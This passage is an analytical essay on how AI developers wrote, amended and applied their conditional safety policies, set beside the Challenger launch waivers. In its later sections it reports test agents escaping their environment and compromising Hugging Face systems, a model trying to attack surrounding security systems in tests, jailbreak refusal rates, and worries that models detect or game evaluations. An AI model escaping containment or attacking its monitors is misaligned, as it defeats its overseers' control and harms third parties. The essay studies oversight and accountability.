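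Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The Presidential Commission's findings partly support him. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that the crew could die if the same failure happened in a joint between segments. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Neither engineer had come to see the damage as normal, but they couldn't stop a launch. Perrow's account better explains why the engineers' doubts made so little difference, though Vaughan's is better at explaining why managers could approve each flight in good faith.

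Six safe flights were very weak evidence of safety. If one launch in 25 ended in disaster, six in a row would still succeed 78 per cent of the time. The condition of the rings after each flight was much better evidence, and it was mostly bad. The earlier flights also couldn't show that it was safe to launch in much colder weather, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch. Heat or gas had damaged the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid this pattern.

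Mulloy had to have the boosters ready to fly and also decide whether the launch constraint should stop them, while NASA was trying to launch more often. The astronauts bore the risk of his waivers but had no say in them, unlike a lender, who decides whether to waive a covenant and can charge for it. John Young, the chief astronaut, later called the booster joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

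## How AI developers wrote and rewrote their conditional commitments

Mulloy waived his launch constraint one flight at a time and left the rule in place. AI developers can go further by rewriting their own safety policies when the response they promised starts to look too burdensome. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all amended their policies, so what each company has promised depends on the version of its policy.

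### The terms of the three policies

The table compares the main versions. Anthropic's current terms come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Policy | Trigger | Promised response | Who reads the trigger | Who can amend | Clause about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | A model reaches the next AI Safety Level | Pause until that level's safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | May loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
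| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Anthropic can't show that a model is well below a threshold | Stronger safeguards, or no training or deployment | Anthropic | Same | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic judges that a threshold has been crossed | The company's own safety plans, with delay in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same | Both promises of delay depend on rivals |
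| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | Risk is still High or Critical after safeguards | No deployment at High, no further development at Critical | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, second version (April 2025) | A model's capability is High or Critical | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Management, advised by an internal group | OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable ones |
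| Google DeepMind, second version (February 2025) | A model comes close to a Critical Capability Level | A response plan, with a safety review before general release | Google's internal committees | Google | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

OpenAI's first framework graded each model's risk from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon might be rated High at first and Medium once filters blocked the dangerous answers, and OpenAI could then release it. If a model's risk was still High after safeguards, OpenAI could develop the model further but not release it. If the risk was still Critical, OpenAI also had to stop developing the model.

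The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets safeguard requirements according to a model's capabilities. At the High level, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. At the Critical level, they must also be in place during development. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. That default is more definite than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but "further development" is open to interpretation, since a company could stop training a model and keep using it internally.

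On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching or approaching the Critical levels. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also announced stronger monitoring and said it would introduce safeguards earlier in development. Those steps would make its practice stricter, but they don't show whether the new text would keep the halt.

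Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking extra precautions, if a model approached a critical level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic took a similar step a year later and drew heavy criticism, probably because its earlier promise had sounded much firmer.

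### Releases written for rivals

By April 2025 all three companies had some way to relax their safeguards in response to a competitor's conduct. Each company's wording determines how bad that conduct has to be and what the company must do before relaxing its safeguards.

GovAI traces how Anthropic widened the clause that allowed it to loosen its restrictions. Under version 1.0, the company might do so if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Ordinary competition from a less careful company wouldn't have qualified. The clause in version 2.0, which was in a footnote, required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

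OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company must first confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must also announce any change to its requirements, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Having to announce the change is a small deterrent to using the clause, because OpenAI would have to admit that it was lowering its standards.

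The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because it can become easier to meet once a rival has raised that risk. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 5 per cent, and OpenAI's own release under looser safeguards would raise it to 5.5. Half a point may not seem meaningful next to 5 per cent, though it would have been a large increase from 1. Four more developers could reason the same way and each add half a point, raising the risk by another two points. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

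### Eight amendments in 34 months

Anthropic has changed its policy far more often than OpenAI. It made eight amendments between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months, with five of them in 2026. By comparison, the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it about every nine months, and the borrower needs the bank's consent to change the terms.

Some changes corrected rules that Anthropic had written before it understood a danger well. Version 1.0 of its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep going without human help. Version 2.0 made that ability a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but didn't automatically require the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and no longer thought this level of ability needed ASL-3 protection. Version 2.0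 also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Other changes followed Anthropic's own lapses. Anthropic found four when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, though one reading of the policy required an amendment. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

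Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought the lapses had posed minimal risk, and the margin seems to have required more precision than anyone's tests could provide. Still, in three of the four cases Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule it had fallen short of. The Flight Safety Foundation's advisers had likewise proposed changing limits that crews ignored, though their reviewers wanted a trial first.

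Several of the 2026 amendments strengthened oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The July version newly requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also lets the company limit the completely unredacted version to 200 employees. Previously, Anthropic had to share that version with all staff who had regular clearance.

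Anthropic publishes these changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Anyone can read Anthropic's changelog, whereas the NASA officials who might have overruled Mulloy never learned of his waivers. Publishing an amendment makes it easier to criticise but doesn't give critics the power to stop it.

### What version 3.0 replaced

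Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself in its first lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that wording.

Anthropic now keeps two lists of protective measures: those it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take. The lists differ most clearly at the threshold for automated AI research, where the industry list calls for a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. That would probably require something like Security Level 4, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The company's own list includes ambitious research into security, central records of AI development that AI systems search for threats, and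 systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic therefore promises to work on the security problem, but not to solve it before going ahead.

GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it commits to weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, it now keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones the old policy would have required. But the change applies to future requirements, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

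Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. One is a risk report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must state how much danger remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already pose. An outside party must review the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to assess Anthropic's conclusions.

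The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's early record on these goals is good. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. But Anthropic chose these goals and graded its own work, and launching a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to provide.

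The board still has to approve any further amendment after consulting the trust. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, so it has more influence than the right to be consulted alone would give it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could in principle do this to get around the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model for safety.

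### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

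| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | It will delay as needed until, as far as it can tell, its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
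| A competitor is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all such competitors are safe | No promise to delay |

If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The situation in the third row is probably the most likely, and it is the one the critics fear most. Several companies are developing models of similar ability, and evidence about their internal safeguards is hard to get. The second promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. If three rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying as safe, all three would qualify only about half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

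The first promise can lapse while Anthropic is keeping it, because the length of a pause would depend on the competition as well as on the danger. Suppose the company is eight months ahead and regards anything above three months as a significant lead. If it stops and its rivals don't, the promise lapses after about five months, whether or not the risk is contained. The delay could still be valuable, because five months of work might produce better safeguards.

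Neither promise covers a model that could help design a new biological weapon unless the model also meets the automated-research threshold. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. GovAI notes it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unilateral commitments.

The promises may already matter, because *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Whether it must delay therefore depends on how soon it expects a highly capable model and what it believes about its rivals.

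Anthropic can also pause when no promise requires it to, and the policy says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That condition is a belief held inside the company, so outsiders could not tell when it had been met.

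### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might take the lead. Its announcement also cited ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and the concern that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. It referred to RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, isn't currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

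Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to devise conditional commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explained why he thought the change was needed. He thought the old policy had worked best when its target was difficult but achievable. Making Claude resistant to users who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons took work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubted that they would have done it without something like the policy. He was less sure that the results had been worth the effort. He thought the effects on information security were mixed, because staff had put a lot of work into a few measures and were confused about what the standard was for.

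Karnofsky believed the policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement about the later levels. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could build the expected defences in that time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should slow down like that on its own. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, or that weak safeguards met the standard.

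This argument fits the evidence from other fields, where people who will bear the consequences of declaring a trigger are often slow to declare it. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had met a threshold, based on forecasts and while it was still assessing the data, which is at least consistent with Karnofsky's view that a softer rule makes candour easier. But unlike under the old policy, the declaration didn't commit the company to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. A developer may become more willing to admit that a condition has been met because the admission requires less of it.

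The argument about rivals is harder to test. If Anthropic paused and a reckless developer took the lead, everyone could be less safe. That depends on how far behind the other developers are, whether they would learn less without Anthropic to follow, and whether a pause would persuade governments to act. One critic replied to Karnofsky's post that "cautious" isn't a permanent quality of a company. If Anthropic matches a reckless rival's speed to stay ahead, it gives up some of the caution that was supposed to make its lead valuable.

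GovAI's reviewers initially viewed the new policy negatively but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that it contributed little to the risk.

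That objection applies to the new policy too. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk, although the board and the trust must approve if that argument plays a major part. One advantage of the old promise was that it required Anthropic to point to a particular rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept that requirement and added the new reports.

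### Whether anyone had reason to rely on the promise

The critics object both to the loss of the pause and to how Anthropic had described it. One of them, replying to Karnofsky's post, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. The critic had been asking them about a different promise, that Anthropic would not push forward the state of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that Anthropic had made that promise and said the Responsible Scaling Policy was the explicit commitment people should hold the company to.

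This is one person's recollection of private conversations, and the critic already distrusted Anthropic. But the critic exempted Karnofsky, because his statements had seemed clear and consistent, and that makes the account more believable than a blanket accusation would be. Karnofsky also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it couldn't later back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI also concluded that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

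Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. Someone who had defended the old policy in public replied that he had claimed only that the text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, not that the text would never change. A critic answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

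That answer is slightly overstated, because a rule that its maker can amend may still influence behaviour. Amending it takes work, attracts attention and can damage trust. Anthropic did build and activate its ASL-3 safeguards under a policy that it was free to change. But the critic is right about the comparison with Ulysses. His crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic's board could loosen the policy whenever it agreed with the company's executives. This made the policy weaker than a promise, by Schelling's definition, from the start.

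Readers still had good reason to treat the policy as more than a statement of current intentions. Anthropic called it a public commitment and named the condition for a pause, and employees vouched for it in conversation, if the testimony is accurate. A reasonable person could conclude that Anthropic would revise the details but would pause if its safeguards fell behind, unless one of the exceptions in the text applied. It would have been less reasonable to assume that the promise was permanent or that Anthropic would keep it whatever the consequences.

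How foreseeable the release was depends on when someone read the policy. Readers could see from the first version that the board could amend it. But Karnofsky has said Anthropic always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones, and that description fits the later versions much better than the first. In 2023 the policy had an exception for an emergency close to global catastrophe. From October 2024, someone who read the footnotes closely could have predicted that Anthropic wouldn't let a less careful rival overtake it. Karnofsky had proposed a similar clause in his 2024 paper.

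Even the broader clause didn't cover Anthropic's removal of the pause in 2026, because Anthropic didn't claim that any rival had met the clause's conditions. In the new policy, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Because Anthropic removed the pause in advance by amending the policy, it never had to show that the escape clause's conditions had been met.

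Anthropic was better placed than its readers to foresee this. It said in the February announcement that it had recognised from the beginning that it would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. Courts are reluctant to excuse a party from a contract because of a risk that the party foresaw and could have covered in the terms. Anthropic could have made the later promises depend on government help, or on similar promises from its rivals. The policy would have sounded less impressive in 2023, but people deciding whether to work for the company or support it would have had a better idea of what it was likely to do.

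GovAI argued in its review that if Anthropic really thought collective action was the problem, it should press harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and pace development across the industry. This proposal is much closer to what Anthropic's own reasoning requires, but it came about nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause.

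## What AI developers did when their thresholds were reached

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before the condition for a pause had been met, so nobody can know whether the company would have paused. Other conditions in developers' policies have been met since May 2025, leaving a short record of how the companies responded. In every case, the developer decided for itself whether the condition had been met and whether its response was enough.

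### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, was the first of the company's models to need the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards before release unless a model's abilities were clearly below the thresholds.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that somebody could try to make something like COVID, and that the company's modelling "suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic hadn't shown that the model could do this, but under its policy, doubt was enough to require the ASL-3 safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards and announced that it had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic therefore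 followed its rule as written, which is the first of the five outcomes.

Following the rule seems to have been easy by the time it applied, because Anthropic had already built the safeguards. Karnofsky hoped conditional commitments would lead companies to prepare in this way. If the safeguards had been six months from completion, Anthropic would have had to choose between following the rule and going ahead with the release. The episode is good evidence that the policy made the company prepare, but weak evidence of what it would have done if it hadn't been ready.

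Two related rules changed before they could cause trouble. One was Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which the company narrowed to exclude more kinds of insider in a policy version that took effect eight days before Opus 4's release. Anthropic must have been close to a decision about the model by then, so it loosened the rule as the condition arrived.

The other rule came from the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete reports that this meant publishing the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before training an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 the policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic discussed its removal of the promise in a marked-up copy linked from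 its page of past versions, but didn't mention it in the page's main text.

That revision came seven months before the release, so Anthropic may not have made it with a particular model in mind. But the promise would have been useful in May 2025, when Anthropic said it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 and outsiders had no published tests to check that claim against.

### OpenAI's High level

In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability level in biology, OpenAI said it planned to strengthen its safeguards, test more widely, consult outside experts and add security controls. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution in both cases, without having established that the model had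 reached the High level.

Google DeepMind's policy includes a similar precaution, with alerts set some way below its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert for cyber-attack but not the level itself, and that the company was speeding up its work on safeguards. A company can acknowledge reaching an alert more easily than reaching a threshold, because it doesn't have to admit that the model is already dangerous.

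It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient at the High level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later High-level model, refused 59 per cent of the forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI also used separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and looked for abuse afterwards. By its own assessment, OpenAI followed the rule, but outsiders cannot tell from such figures whether the remaining risk was small enough.

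The rule also had a gap. At the High level, the framework required safeguards to be in place before a model was released, but not during development. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards it used on its released products at the time would have prevented this. It hadn't applied them to the test, and the framework didn't require it to.

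OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in its monitoring. It had focused on the areas it thought riskiest, internal use of its best models and its largest training runs, and hadn't monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. After the incident, it announced an extension of the framework to cover training, which addresses this gap.

### Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber-attack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

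On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for its unreleased model Astra. The next day it announced the finding and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

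On 18 August OpenAI gave more details. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra that it hadn't yet moved to more secure systems. It said it would move safety research first.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

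There is a good case that the rule worked. OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, and more than three weeks before it was sure that the condition had been met. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, so without the framework OpenAI might have had no particular reason to single it out.

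OpenAI did less than its framework seems to have required. The text called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune also describes the framework as committing the company to pause model development once the threshold was reached. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. It continued some training and testing of Astra that met them, and by 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements for its research as a whole.

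The disagreement depends partly on what "further development" means. If the halt applied to all development, OpenAI followed the rule only in part. If it applied only to work without adequate safeguards, the company may have followed it as written, by specifying the safeguards quickly and stopping whatever fell short. The disagreement also depends on when the threshold was reached. OpenAI formally declared the Critical level on 1 September, when it already considered its safeguards adequate, so on a strict reading the halt was never required. A company that can choose the date of the declaration can ensure this outcome, whether or not OpenAI did so deliberately.

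OpenAI also controlled every step of the decision. It wrote the security requirements when it was already approaching the threshold, judged which work met them, and decided that the result was good enough for release. It planned to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but didn't say they would have a veto.

The results OpenAI published do show an improvement. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

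These results leave room for doubt. If an attacker had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals on each attempt, they would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59 per cent of the time. The classifiers and account monitoring are supposed to prevent repeated attempts, but OpenAI gave no single figure for how well all the layers worked together. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when a model might recognise the test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

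During the same weeks, OpenAI adopted a much narrower conditional rule, which may be easier to follow because nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous in general. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff responsible, much like the automatic alerts that Blajev and Curtis wanted in cockpits. The staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The rule still relies on staff to carry out the pause, and OpenAI hasn't said how often they have had to do so.

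### A threshold for research that speeds itself up

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the whole company's progress as well as a single model's abilities, which makes it unusually hard to tell whether the threshold has been reached. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 version, which called for new protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much. By July 2026 the tests had changed to whether a model could replace the whole research staff, or whether the pace of AI progress had doubled or soon would.

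The new policy has no equivalent of the entry-level test. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. A model might have met an entry-level test sooner and given the company practice in responding before one reached the more serious threshold.

To judge whether the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing much to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice as much effort may not produce twice as much progress.

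In its August risk report, Anthropic described how it had revised this threshold. The revised policy took effect on 8 July, and METR later thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic therefore redefined the threshold around the time it may have crossed it. A reasonable argument for the change is that the danger comes from how quickly new abilities appear, and busy researchers may feel far more productive than their results justify. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR put the company's overall progress at only about 1.9 times its earlier rate. But on the looser reading that the old wording allowed, Anthropic would have reached the threshold much earlier.

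Anthropic and METR assessed the pace of progress repeatedly during 2026. According to hugobowne's summary, *Overview*, Anthropic estimated a large acceleration in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview but attributed it to human research. (A system card is the test report a developer publishes with a model.) In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold either. Zinner describes the August risk report and METR's review of it, and the blogger thezvi gives the figures from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

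| Assessment in 2026 | Progress compared with the earlier rate | Conclusion about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the faster trend begins | Not crossed, because people made the advances |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 times | Not crossed |
| METR's review of that report, 5 November | 1.97 times, from the unredacted report's own figures | Plausibly crossed by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against |
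| METR's wider investigation, 5 November | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | One METR researcher read the findings as showing it had been crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) | Not crossed by this model, but uncertain |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, 10 November | No figure | Met, on expected progress |

Anthropic's reasons for finding the threshold unmet changed during the year. In April most of the estimated range was above 2, so Anthropic based its conclusion on the cause of the acceleration. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it had interviewed the people responsible for the advance and confirmed that the AI models of the time hadn't given them significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the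 advance were "research-sensitive".

By November, the cause of the speed-up was much less of an obstacle to meeting the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.) The finding that Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold rested instead on the pace, which Anthropic estimated at just under 2. Each finding may have been honest, but requiring several things at once makes delay more likely, because a developer can find that the threshold hasn't been met if any one of them is missing.

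Anthropic also fitted the trend to its data 100 times to get a range of estimates for Mythos 5.2, and 32 of them were 2 or higher. thezvi argued that the company therefore couldn't claim with any confidence that it was below the threshold. METR had tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one, and thezvi thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model to stay under 2. This is speculation, and a model can lose ability during later training for other reasons. But borrowers do arrange their accounts to stay just within a loan covenant, so outsiders should check an estimate this close to the limit.

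Whether 1.88 counts as below the threshold depends on who has the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was well below a threshold, which it couldn't have done with an interval reaching 2.28. Under version 3.4, the condition holds only if Anthropic determines that it does. A policy that combined the old burden of proof with the new definition would probably have taken effect by the summer, when figures in Anthropic's private report implied 1.97.

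### The announcement in the prospectus

Anthropic acknowledged the trigger in the prospectus for its planned share sale. On 26 October, it warned there that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had already occurred. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company also said that it might soon meet the threshold, that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control over AI development.

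On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have had a stronger reason to be candid with investors than with everyone else, because companies can face legal claims over misleading statements in a prospectus, whereas its policy was voluntary.

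The determination concerned the company's future progress, while the system card published the day before concerned a single model, so the two don't contradict each other. The rule lets an expected acceleration meet the threshold, which is one of its better features because benchmark scores only show an acceleration after the research behind it is finished. If Anthropic needed six months of results to confirm that its pace had doubled, by then it would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

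Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company, listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

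It is also unclear whether the acknowledgement was late. If the company crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took nearly four months to say so. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed it. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't done so by July. An error of a few per cent in either direction would change the answer, so this is weaker evidence of evasion than the delay alone suggests.

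Anthropic's policy did not require a pause once the threshold was met. GovAI explains that the company had committed to pursuing the goals in its safety roadmap and had already met some of them.

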